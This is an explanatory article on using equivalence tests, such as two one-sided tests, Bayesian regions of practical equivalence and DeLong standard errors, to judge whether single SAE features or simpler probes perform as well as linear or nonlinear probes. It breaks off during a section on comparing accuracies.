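# Equivalence testing for comparing probe performance in interpretability studies

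## What would it take to show that two probes perform equally well?

Equivalence testing is a statistical method for showing that two quantities differ by less than an amount fixed in advance. It was developed in pharmacology, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it much as it absorbs the original. Interpretability researchers face the same task when they report that a simple way of reading a model's internal state performs as well as a more complex one. Most such reports rest on a test that found no significant difference, which cannot show that the two methods perform equally well.

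### Probes, single features and their scores

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes the list at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on a front page, and trained probes on the activations at the last token of each prompt. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the products to get a score, and a higher score means a more confident "yes". A nonlinear probe adds at least one more layer of computation between the activations and the score.

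A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its builders hope that each latent will respond to one recognisable concept, although *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) notes that recent work questions whether they do. A single feature is one neuron or one SAE latent whose activation serves directly as the score, so there are no weights to fit once someone has picked the feature.

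A single SAE latent is appealing because people can inspect what activates it. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes the usual low-effort method, which is to run a large body of text through the model and list the five tokens that activated each latent most. On about 83.5 million tokens of mathematics, this labeled 99% of an SAE's 131,072 latents. One could also list the top tokens for a linear probe's total score, but the probe's weights would still be spread over hundreds or thousands of unlabeled activations. If a single latent performs as well as the probe, the latent is therefore preferable.

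Linear probes have a similar advantage over nonlinear ones because they need fewer parameters. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used linear probes with one weight per activation plus a constant. For a model with 896 activations per token, such a probe has 897 parameters, while a network with one hidden layer of 64 units has about 57,000.

Researchers can compare two readouts by accuracy or by AUC (also written AUROC). Accuracy is the share of test items that a readout labels correctly, using a chosen threshold above which a score counts as "yes". AUC needs no threshold and is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half.

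Take five test items. The three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one positive and one negative:

- The positive at 0.9 beats both negatives, for 2 points.
- The positive at 0.6 ties with one negative and beats the other, for 1.5 points.
- The positive at 0.3 loses to one negative and beats the other, for 1 point.

The AUC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Accuracy on the same five items depends on the threshold. It is 60% with a threshold of 0.5 and 80% with 0.2. A random readout has an expected AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1.

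### Why "no significant difference" does not establish a match

Suppose a single feature reaches an AUC of 0.88 on a test set and a linear probe reaches 0.90. A different sample of test items, or another training run, would have given a slightly different gap. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation that the estimated gap would have over many repetitions of the study.

In the simplest case, a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in 95% of repetitions. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reports that many people overstate how certain it is that a particular interval contains the true value. It also reports that readers who see intervals are less likely to say categorically that an effect is present or absent.

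The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true gap were zero. By convention, researchers call a difference "significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. For the simple interval just described, this happens exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero.

Now suppose the single feature truly trails the linear probe by 0.03, and the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.02. The estimated gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.02, or about 0.039. Estimates scatter around the true gap, which is 0.46 standard errors below that threshold, so only about 32% of studies would find a significant difference. The other 68% would report "no significant difference" even though the two readouts differ by an amount that many researchers would care about.

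Noisier studies are more likely to find no significant difference between two probes. The table shows the share of studies that would do so when the gap is sizeable and when it is trivial.

| Standard error of the gap | True gap 0.03 | True gap 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 68% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 95% |
| 0.005 | under 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.0005 | under 0.1% | 2% |

A researcher who takes a non-significant difference to mean that two probes match is most likely to report a match with a tiny test set, as in the top row. A non-significant result does carry a little evidence of equality. With a standard error of 0.02, it occurs 95% of the time when the true gap is zero and 68% of the time when the gap is 0.03, so it favours zero by a factor of 1.4. Someone who began with even odds between the two would end at 58% for no gap, which is too weak to support a published claim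 of equality.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the mistake as common among researchers, and it is common in machine learning too. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, observe that researchers often call one training method "on par" with another because two or three runs of each showed no significant difference. In machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) found that researchers typically claim similarity by inspection, without a test.

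Two non-significant results from the same study can differ in how well they support a claim of equal performance. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) worked with networks that process EEG recordings (electrical activity from the brain). An earlier paper had reported that extra training of the network's last block raised the AUC for seizure detection by 36.2 points in one network and 29.5 in another, compared with a linear probe on the unmodified network (a point is 0.01 of AUC). When Johny and Sankoorikal started both arms from the pretrained weights and corrected the probe, the gain was −0.6 points for the first network (95% interval −3.8 to +2.6) and +0.01 for the second (−0.02 to +0.04). Both intervals contain zero, and either is enough to reject a gain of thirty points, which was the study's main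 purpose. Only the second would support the claim that the two procedures perform alike, because it confines the gain to a few hundredths of a point, at least for that one split of patients, while the first allows a loss of nearly four points.

Sorting results by significance can even put them in the wrong order, because a large difference can be non-significant while a smaller one is significant. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, derived a set of concept detectors from the signs of a language model's weights, without training, and compared it with SAEs. They fitted a small probe on the best few features from each set and measured its accuracy on held-out documents, over four datasets with three random seeds each. At layer 5, with one feature, the untrained detectors were less accurate by 0.032, but the difference was not significant because the 95% interval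 contained zero. At layer 25, with twenty features, they were less accurate by only 0.004, an eighth as much, but this difference was significant because the interval (±0.003) excluded zero.

Nalagatla and colleagues do not claim a match for that cell at layer 5, but they do report "parity" at layer 25 with fifty features, where the difference was +0.002 ± 0.006. This interval excludes a gap of 0.01 in either direction, so the claim is well supported for anyone who regards 0.01 as negligible. The interval supports the claim because it is narrow. The wide interval at layer 5 also contained zero, so containing zero adds no support.

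The shortfall of 0.004 is also a small example of the opposite problem, which the bottom row of the table shows more clearly. In a large enough study, a gap of 0.002 is significant 98 times in 100, and a reader who takes "significant" to mean "important" will discard a good substitute. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, faced this problem when testing whether language models can report that someone has altered their activations. Over 11,216 paired trials, the models' reports separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of about 0.5007. Ferrara argues that an ordinary test against 0.5 is the wrong test with so many trials, because effects too small to matter can still be significant, and used an equivalence test to bound the advantage over chance below 0.0015. That study compared the reports with guessing rather than with another probe, but the same reasoning applies.

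### Four claims and two errors

No study can show that a difference is exactly zero. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that researchers can show that any difference is too small to matter, but they must first set a margin, the size below which a difference doesn't matter. A margin makes it possible to distinguish four claims that papers tend to conflate. In these claims, the gap is the candidate's AUC minus the reference's, so a negative gap means the candidate is worse.

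- **No difference was detected.** The interval for the gap contains zero. This describes the study as much as the probes, and no margin enters into it.
- **The candidate is equivalent.** The gap lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), has to rule out a deficit of margin size and an excess of margin size separately.
- **The candidate is non-inferior.** The gap lies above minus the margin. The candidate may be much better than the reference, and nobody minds.
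- **The candidate is better.** The gap lies above zero.

Here are four invented results, judged against a margin of 0.02. A "no" means the data don't establish the claim, though it may still be true.

| Estimated gap (95% interval) | Difference detected | Equivalent | Non-inferior | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.010 (−0.045 to +0.025) | no | no | no | no |
| −0.001 (−0.011 to +0.009) | no | yes | yes | no |
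| −0.005 (−0.008 to −0.002) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| +0.015 (+0.004 to +0.026) | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only the first result is inconclusive, because the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. If a paper reports only significance, readers cannot distinguish this result from the second. In the third, the candidate is detectably worse but by a negligible amount, and these two findings are compatible. Tomek and colleagues illustrate the same three situations with the heart rates of two groups, treating three beats per minute as the largest difference that does not matter.

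Showing that one probe beats another by more than zero is a weak claim, because the difference may still be negligible. In *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) propose a single procedure that tests whether an effect lies below, within or above the band of negligible values, so a probe counts as better only if its advantage exceeds the margin. Some probe comparisons show gaps large enough to make this refinement unnecessary. On synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed positives and false alarms) of 0.974 for linear probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE-based readout. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, reports 0.85 for a trained probe and 0.73 for the best single latent at recognising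 helices. The choice of claim matters when the scores are close, which is when authors tend to call probes "comparable".

Whether a paper needs to show equivalence or only non-inferiority depends on its purpose. Non-inferiority is enough if the paper aims to replace a linear probe with a single feature that people can inspect. It is also enough if the paper argues that a nonlinear probe extracts nothing a linear one misses, since the linear probe then only has to be not worse by more than the margin. Equivalence is the right claim when a difference in either direction would count against the paper's thesis.

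Each of these claims holds only for the reference that the researchers built. Carmichael reported that a linear probe and a matched two-layer network were equivalent within 0.03 across ten models, measured by correlation rather than AUC. In a separate comparison, Carmichael tuned the network's training settings for each model. The network then led by 0.024 to 0.067 in the seven models where the signal was strong enough to read well, and by more than 0.03 in six of them. The first result may be sound for the untuned network, but it doesn't extend to nonlinear probes in general.

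One error a study can make when testing for equivalence is false equivalence, which means declaring two probes equivalent when the true gap is at least as large as the margin. This can lead researchers to adopt an inferior probe in the belief that it has been shown to be as good. With a margin of 0.03, a true gap of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.02, treating "not significant" as "equal" produces this error in 68% of studies. An equivalence test at the 5% level keeps the rate to at most 5%, provided its assumptions hold.

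The other failure is an inconclusive result. Knopov and Shvai describe a comparison of two ways of training an image model, whose average AUCs were within 0.006 of each other. With a margin of 0.01 and two runs per method, the test did not establish equivalence, and they estimated by simulation that such a design would do so only about 3% of the time. In language-model evaluation, *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* tested three pairs of measurement conditions on 198 questions, with a margin set in advance, and all three results were inconclusive. Johny and Sankoorikal ran their equivalence analysis after the fact, with a margin of three points, and found equivalence in 12 of 18 comparisons. They list the other six as unresolved, although a report based only on significance tests would probably have counted most of them as matches.

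## How does an equivalence test reach its verdict?

In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis (the claim that researchers try to reject) is that the gap is zero. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. Researchers claim that the two readouts match only if the data are hard to reconcile with a gap that large. Equivalence is therefore hard to establish with a small or noisy study, even though such a study can easily produce a result of "no significant difference".

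### Two one-sided tests

Let Δ be the true gap (the candidate's AUC minus the reference's), d the estimated gap, m the margin and SE the standard error of d. The hypotheses are:

- Null: Δ ≤ −m or Δ ≥ m
- Alternative: −m < Δ < m

The null covers two situations, a deficit of at least m and an excess of at least m. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined a procedure that tests each with an ordinary one-sided test, using these two statistics:

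L = (d + m) / SE

U = (d − m) / SE

L is the number of standard errors by which the estimate lies above −m, so a large positive L is evidence against a deficit as large as m. U is the same distance measured from +m, so a large negative U is evidence against an excess as large as m. At the 5% level, a researcher rejects the deficit if L is above 1.645, rejects the excess if U is below −1.645, and claims equivalence only after rejecting both.

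Suppose a single feature trails a linear probe by 0.01 of AUC, with a standard error of 0.012 (estimating it is a problem of its own). With a margin of 0.03:

- L = (−0.01 + 0.03) / 0.012 = 1.67, with a p-value of 0.048
- U = (−0.01 − 0.03) / 0.012 = −3.33, with a p-value of 0.0004

Both p-values are below 0.05, so the feature is equivalent to the probe within 0.03, though only just. With a margin of 0.02, L falls to 0.83 and its p-value rises to 0.20. The researcher can still reject an excess of 0.02 or more (U = −2.5, p = 0.006), but not a deficit of that size. An ordinary test for a difference isn't significant either (p = 0.40), so the result is inconclusive. As Schuirmann words it, such a study has shown neither that the two are equivalent nor that they aren't, so a further study of the same pair could still establish equivalence. With the same estimated gap, the standard error would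 have to fall to about 0.006 for the feature to pass at 0.02.

The cut-off of 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and assumes the standard error is known accurately. Schuirmann used Student's t distribution, which has larger cut-offs when the standard error is estimated from few observations. With ten degrees of freedom (roughly, eleven independent observations of the gap), the cut-off is 1.81. The feature's L of 1.67 is below that, so the feature would fail even at a margin of 0.03.

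### Why the larger p-value decides

Equivalence requires both tests to reject their null hypotheses, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the weaker of the two results. Researchers therefore report the larger p-value, which is 0.048 in the example. Lakens notes that they need not report the other test separately, because its p-value is smaller and must be significant if this one is.

Hauck and Anderson had proposed a different rule, in which the p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values. Schuirmann shows that a study can pass under this rule even when it can reject neither a deficit nor an excess. For example, one-sided p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 would give a passing 0.04.

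Researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false finding. TOST needs no such correction. Suppose the candidate is truly worse by exactly the margin. To declare equivalence, the study must wrongly reject the deficit, which happens 5% of the time. It must also reject the excess, and adding a requirement can only lower the 5%. In symbols, whenever Δ ≤ −m,

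P(reject both) ≤ P(reject the deficit) ≤ 5%.

The same argument applies to a true excess, and the gap can't be both a deficit and an excess. Statisticians call a test of this form an intersection–union test. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) used the idea to unify the methods for comparing drugs.

A correction is necessary when passing any one of several tests is enough for the claim. If a researcher tests a feature at ten layers and reports a match wherever it passes, each layer adds a chance of a false equivalence. With ten independent tests, a 5% error rate for each, and every true gap exactly at the margin, the chance of at least one false equivalence is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A claim that the feature matches at all ten layers would need no correction, though it would be much harder to establish. Berger draws this contrast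 in an exchange with Senn, *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014), noting that when one pass is enough, each test must have an error rate below the one the researcher wants overall.

### The same test as a confidence interval

TOST at the 5% level gives the same verdict as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. The proof is short. TOST establishes equivalence exactly when

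(d + m) / SE > 1.645 and (d − m) / SE < −1.645.

The standard error is positive, so multiplying both inequalities by it and rearranging gives

d − 1.645 × SE > −m and d + 1.645 × SE < m.

The left-hand sides are the lower and upper ends of the 90% interval. Each step also works in reverse, so the two procedures always agree. Knopov and Shvai give the same proof with t cut-offs, for AUCs averaged over training runs.

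In the example, the 90% interval runs from −0.0297 to about +0.010. The lower end is just inside a margin of 0.03 and well outside one of 0.02.

A 5% equivalence test uses a 90% interval because the interval leaves 5% in each tail, and each one-sided test concerns one tail. The true gap can't lie beyond both margins, so the two error rates aren't added together. Requiring the 95% interval to fit inside the margins amounts to testing at the 2.5% level. The feature would then fail with a margin of 0.03, because its 95% interval reaches −0.034. A pair of readouts that passes with a 95% interval also passes with the narrower 90% one.

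Berger and Hsu warn against assuming that the correspondence holds for equivalence tests in general. The proof depends on the interval having equal tails. A 90% interval with 8% in one tail and 2% in the other could let the rate of false equivalence reach 8%.

### Four outcomes

Lakens describes four possible outcomes of running both an ordinary difference test and an equivalence test. The invented results below illustrate them with a margin of 0.03.

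| Estimated gap | SE | 90% interval | p (difference) | p (equivalence) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.030 to +0.010 | 0.40 | 0.048 | equivalent, no difference detected |
| −0.010 | 0.004 | −0.017 to −0.003 | 0.012 | under 0.001 | different yet equivalent |
| −0.040 | 0.012 | −0.060 to −0.020 | under 0.001 | 0.80 | different, not equivalent |
| −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.043 to +0.023 | 0.62 | 0.16 | inconclusive |

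Three of the rows have the same estimated gap, and only the standard error separates their verdicts.

The shortfall that Nalagatla and colleagues measured at layer 25 is a real case of "different yet equivalent" if one accepts a margin of 0.01. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) gives another from the wider field of machine learning, in a comparison of two standard classifiers on a hepatitis data set. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the 100 accuracy differences and 0.048 with all 100, so the difference became significant even though Benavoli and colleagues put it at less than one percentage point.

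In the third outcome, the test fails to show equivalence, but that doesn't establish that the gap exceeds the margin. The interval in that row reaches up to −0.020, so a true deficit of 0.025 remains plausible. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, declaring a relevant difference only if the whole 90% interval lies outside the margin. The study compared robot controllers that compute each action in several steps with the same controllers limited to one step, using a margin of three percentage points of success. Of 36 comparisons in simulation, 23 showed equivalence, six showed a relevant difference, and seven were inconclusive.

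For one controller, FLOWER, the interval for the advantage of several steps ran from +0.4 to +4.6 points. It excludes zero, so the advantage is detectable, but the advantage could be smaller or larger than three points. Lakens's scheme would class this result as different and not equivalent, while the stricter rule makes it inconclusive. In *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, one of the three inconclusive intervals also excluded zero. The word "inconclusive" alone doesn't show whether a difference was detectable, so readers also need the interval.

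### Non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test drops U and keeps only L, so the candidate passes if the lower end of its 90% interval is above −m. In the worked example, the result is the same because the larger p-value, 0.048, came from L. Switching to non-inferiority rarely helps much when the candidate scores below the reference.

The choice between an equivalence test and a non-inferiority test matters when the candidate scores higher than the method it is compared with. Sujit and colleagues wanted to know whether one step is good enough for a controller called LAP, so a one-step lead of any size would be welcome. On one set of long tasks, LAP succeeded in 92.0% of trials with one step and 90.2% with several. It failed the equivalence test because the one-step version might have been better by more than three percentage points. With 500 trials per setting, treated as independent, the 90%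 interval for the one-step lead is about −1.2 to +4.8 points. LAP would have passed a non-inferiority test with the same margin, since the interval stays above −3 points.

A non-inferiority test puts no upper limit on the candidate's lead, but in probe studies a large lead can indicate a problem. An SAE latent's activation is close to a weighted sum of the same activations that the linear probe takes as input. If a single latent beats the probe by 0.05, one likely explanation is that the researchers trained the probe badly. The latent would still count as non-inferior, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.03 would not show that the two are equivalent.

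Neither test measures whether the two readouts perform well. On the hardest tasks in Sujit and colleagues' study, a small controller called SmolVLA succeeded 1.2% of the time with several steps and 0.7% with one. These rates are well within three points of each other because the controller almost always fails. Two probes can likewise match because both have AUCs near 0.5, so a claim of equivalence should be reported with both scores.

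### From generic drugs to machine learning

Schuirmann worked at the US Food and Drug Administration when the usual method for comparing generic drugs with the originals was what he called the power approach. A company ran an ordinary test of no difference and estimated the test's power to detect a difference as large as the equivalence margin. If the difference was not significant and the estimated power was at least 80%, the company claimed equivalence.

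The power approach penalises precise studies. Schuirmann's example has a margin of 20 units, ten degrees of freedom and an estimated difference of 10. With a standard error of 6, the drugs are judged equivalent because the difference isn't significant. With a standard error of 2, they fail because it is. TOST gives the opposite verdict both times. With the larger standard error, the estimate is only 1.67 standard errors inside the margin, short of the required 1.81. With the smaller one, it is five standard errors inside. The power approach could also wrongly find equivalence in 6% of studies with ten degrees of freedom and 12% with a hundred. Interpretability researchers who defend a non-significant difference by adding a power calculation are using much the same method, with the same faults.

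Schuirmann credits the interval form to an earlier proposal by Westlake. The American rule for generic drugs still uses it, requiring the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' averages to lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, since 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8.

Statisticians have since found more powerful tests, but they disagree about whether to use them. Berger and Hsu derived one that improves on the test then in drug guidelines. Wellek and Blettner, in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*, regard the confidence interval as the simplest method but recommend the most powerful tests possible, so that trials need fewer patients. Lakens considers the gain in power too small to justify the added complexity.

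Lakens's 2017 primer brought TOST to psychologists, along with a spreadsheet and software. He had found the phrase "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which based the claim on a non-significant result. One of his worked examples is a failed replication of a study in which exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments harsher. The two groups' average ratings were 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, the one-sided p-values were 0.001 and 0.004, so the replication ruled out an effect as large as the margin.

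Knopov and Shvai trace equivalence testing for AUC to medical statistics, where Liu and colleagues developed such tests in 2006 for two diagnostic procedures applied to the same patients. Knopov and Shvai extended the approach to machine-learning methods whose scores change with every training run.

### The region of practical equivalence

TOST limits how often researchers will falsely claim a match, but it doesn't give the probability that two particular readouts match. Benavoli and colleagues argue that researchers want to know this probability and should abandon significance tests for Bayesian analysis. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible gaps before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to get a posterior. The analyst also chooses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), the range of gaps too small to matter, and reports how much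 of the posterior lies inside, below and above it. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses a region of ±0.01 for differences in accuracy, but stresses that no limits are uniquely correct.

The region of practical equivalence (ROPE) serves as the margin, and in simple cases the arithmetic is nearly the same. For the feature that trails by 0.01, a flat prior, which gives every possible gap the same weight, produces a normal posterior centred on −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.012.

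| Region | Below | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.03 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.04% |
| ±0.02 | 20% | 79% | 0.6% |

The posterior probabilities that the gap lies below and above the region equal the two p-values from TOST. TOST requires each to be under 5%, while an analyst who wants 95% of the posterior inside the region needs their sum to be under 5%. With an estimated gap of zero and a standard error of 0.0176, 4.4% of the posterior lies beyond each edge of the region at ±0.03. The pair passes TOST, but only 91% of the posterior lies inside the region.

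A TOST verdict of "equivalent at the 5% level" means that the procedure would declare equivalence in at most 5% of studies if the true gap were as large as the margin. A Bayesian verdict of "95.2% inside the region" means that, given the prior and the data, the gap has a 95.2% probability of being negligible. The Bayesian result is more useful when TOST is inconclusive. At ±0.02, for example, it gives odds of nearly four to one that the feature matches.

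But those odds depend on the prior. Suppose the analyst had started with a normal prior centred on zero and been 95% sure that the gap was under 0.02. The same data would then put 98% of the posterior inside ±0.02, enough to declare equivalence although the data failed TOST. Knopov and Shvai point out that the ROPE does not control the error rate as TOST does. An analyst who uses a ROPE should state the prior and show how the result changes under other priors.

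Benavoli and colleagues object to significance tests because no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, so the null hypothesis of zero difference is false before anyone collects data. This objection doesn't apply to TOST, because its null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the margin, which may well be true. They also object that a p-value isn't the probability of a hypothesis, and that objection applies fully to TOST.

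Lakens treats the two methods as answers to different questions and suggests reporting both. In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, Lindley (1998) argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, so the analysis should include the consequences of being wrong. He shows that the result can differ seriously from that of a significance test. For probes, a 79% chance that the gap is under 0.02 may be enough for someone choosing a feature to explore by hand, but too little for someone replacing a probe that a working system depends on.

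## How uncertain is a measured difference in AUC or accuracy?

To run TOST on two readouts, a researcher needs the gap between them, a margin and the standard error of the gap. The gap comes from the test results and the researcher chooses the margin, so only the standard error takes statistical work. The methods below estimate how much the gap between two finished readouts, tested on the same items, would change with a different sample of items. They don't cover variation between training runs, and they assume that the items are independent, which isn't true when, for example, ten questions are about the same passage.

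### The DeLong method for AUC

An AUC is an average over pairs of items, but the pairs overlap. Fifty positives and fifty negatives make 2,500 pairs, and one oddly worded positive text affects fifty of them. Treating the pairs as independent observations would give a standard error that is far too small. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) solved this problem for medical diagnostic tests. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps of the method and applies it to language models that predict dementia from health records.

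The method first gives each item a placement value. For a positive item, this is the share of negatives that it outscores, and for a negative item, it is the share of positives that outscore it. Ties count as half. The table reuses the five items and their scores from the earlier AUC example, treating the scores as a single feature's, and adds invented scores from a linear probe.

| Item | Feature's score | Feature's placement value | Probe's score | Probe's placement value | Difference |
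|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Positive 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Negative 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Negative 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

The AUC equals the average placement value of the positives, and also that of the negatives. Here the feature has an AUC of 0.75 and the probe has an AUC of 0.83, so the difference (feature minus probe) is −0.083.

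The next step is the variance of each AUC (the square of its standard error). The variance of an ordinary average is the variance of the individual values divided by their number. An AUC depends on a sample of positives and a sample of negatives, so it has one such term for each:

Var(AUC) = V₁ / n₁ + V₀ / n₀

V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the placement values among the n₁ positives and the n₀ negatives. This gives 0.0625/3 + 0.125/2 = 0.083 for the feature and 0.083/3 + 0.056/2 = 0.056 for the probe.

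The two AUCs also tend to rise and fall together, because an unusually easy set of texts flatters both readouts. Their covariance measures this. Its formula has the same form, except that C₁ and C₀ are the covariances between the feature's placement values and the probe's:

Cov = C₁ / n₁ + C₀ / n₀

In the example it is 0.0625/3 + 0.083/2 = 0.0625. The variance of the gap is then

Var(gap) = Var(AUC of feature) + Var(AUC of probe) − 2 × Cov

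which comes to 0.083 + 0.056 − 0.125 = 0.014, and the standard error is its square root, 0.12. The last column of the table leads to the same number more directly: take the variance of the differences among the positives, divide by 3, do the same for the negatives with 2, and add. Items on which the readouts have the same placement value can make both AUCs uncertain without making the gap uncertain.

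Ignoring the pairing would leave out the covariance and give a standard error of 0.37, three times as large. Five items are too few for a real test because the method relies on a normal approximation, which needs a reasonably large sample.

According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, the DeLong method assumes that both models are already trained and fixed, and that the test data are independent of the training data. Scoring a linear probe on its training texts violates the second assumption, and using a different variance formula does not fix this.

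### From the standard error to a verdict

The standard error goes into L and U as before. In *Comparing Two Correlated ROC Curves*, Zhao and Li use the DeLong variance in an equivalence test for paired AUCs and describe published work on such tests as sparse.

In *Test of equivalence and non-inferiority for diagnostic accuracy*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2006) describe TOST on the difference between paired AUCs as the existing approach. They proposed testing a standardized difference instead and added a bootstrap version of each test. In simulations with different score distributions, sample sizes and correlations, they found that the bootstrap version of their standardized test produced false findings of equivalence at about the intended rate, even when the scores were skewed. A researcher who sets a margin in units of AUC, such as 0.03, will still want to test the unstandardized difference.

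Take a more realistic case, in which a single feature and a linear probe both score an AUC of 0.90 on 50 positive and 50 negative texts. Before anyone has item-level scores, a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives an approximate variance from the AUC and the number of items alone. With n items in each class and an AUC of A, it simplifies to

Var(AUC) = A(1 − A) × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − A)/(2 − A) + (n − 1)A/(1 + A)] / n²

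*powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) uses an expression that reduces to the same formula when the classes are equal in size. For A = 0.90 and n = 50, the bracket is about 28.7, the variance is 0.00103 and the standard error is 0.032. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty here. Knopov and Shvai note that it assumes exponentially distributed scores, and that at an AUC of 0.90 its variance is 13% larger than for normally distributed scores, which would put the standard error at 0.030.

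Now suppose the correlation between the two AUC estimates is 0.8. The variance of the gap is 2 × 0.00103 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.00041, and its standard error is 0.020. The 90% interval runs from −0.033 to +0.033. Although the two AUCs are identical to two decimals, this study cannot establish equivalence within 0.03 (L = 1.48, p = 0.07). It can establish equivalence within 0.05 (p = 0.007). Finding how many texts a margin of 0.03 would need requires a separate power calculation.

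The correlation matters as much as the number of texts:

| Correlation between the AUC estimates | SE of the gap | 90% interval for a tied pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired analysis) | 0.045 | ±0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | ±0.053 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | ±0.033 |
| 0.95 | 0.010 | ±0.017 |

With a correlation of 0.8, an unpaired analysis would need five times as many texts to get an interval as narrow as a paired analysis gives. The tied pair that passed at 0.05 would fail an unpaired test (p = 0.14). When the correlation is positive, which Grolleau and colleagues describe as typical, an unpaired analysis of paired data is cautious, but it will fail to show that many good substitutes are equivalent.

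The Hanley–McNeil formula is for planning. Once the scores exist, the DeLong method is better because it uses their actual distribution, which can be unusual for an SAE latent. Suppose a latent is active on 40 of the 50 positive texts and on none of the negatives. The other ten positives tie with every negative at zero, so the AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, the same as before. Every negative has a placement value of 0.90, so the variance among the negatives is zero and all the uncertainty comes from the positives. The DeLong standard error is 0.029. The correlation with the probe's AUC will also depend on whether the probe gives low scores to those ten texts.

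Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) provide a full example from outside interpretability in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They tested whether an inspectable model identifies past heart attacks in survey data as well as nine other classifiers. They set an AUC margin of 0.005 in advance and combined paired DeLong statistics with TOST. With their main set of input variables, the inspectable model was non-inferior to all nine and equivalent to eight. It beat the remaining classifier, TabPFN v2, by 0.0042, but the 90% interval (0.0031 to 0.0053) just crossed the margin.

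In their results, the standard errors were also larger for the two models whose predictions were less correlated with the inspectable model's. These were TabPFN and a similar model, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with about 0.99 for the tree-based classifiers. Comparing a single feature with a probe may also give a larger standard error, since the two can rank individual texts quite differently and still have the same AUC.

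Papers often report two AUCs and a DeLong p-value but no interval. A reader can usually recover the standard error of the difference from these numbers. Su and colleagues compared the best versions of two fine-tuned language models on the same 853 people and found AUCs of 0.849 and 0.839, with a two-sided p-value of 0.235. That p-value corresponds to a gap of 1.19 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.010/1.19 = 0.008, and the 90% interval runs from roughly −0.004 to +0.024. The models therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.03 but not one with a margin of 0.02, if one ignores that each was the best of many versions. If a paper reports only the AUCs, the reader can only compute the unpaired interval, which is much wider.

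### Accuracy depends on the disagreements

For accuracy, each readout is simply right or wrong on each item, so a table of four counts holds all the information. Here are invented results for 100 texts:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature right** | 84 | 6 |
| **Feature wrong** | 4 | 6 |

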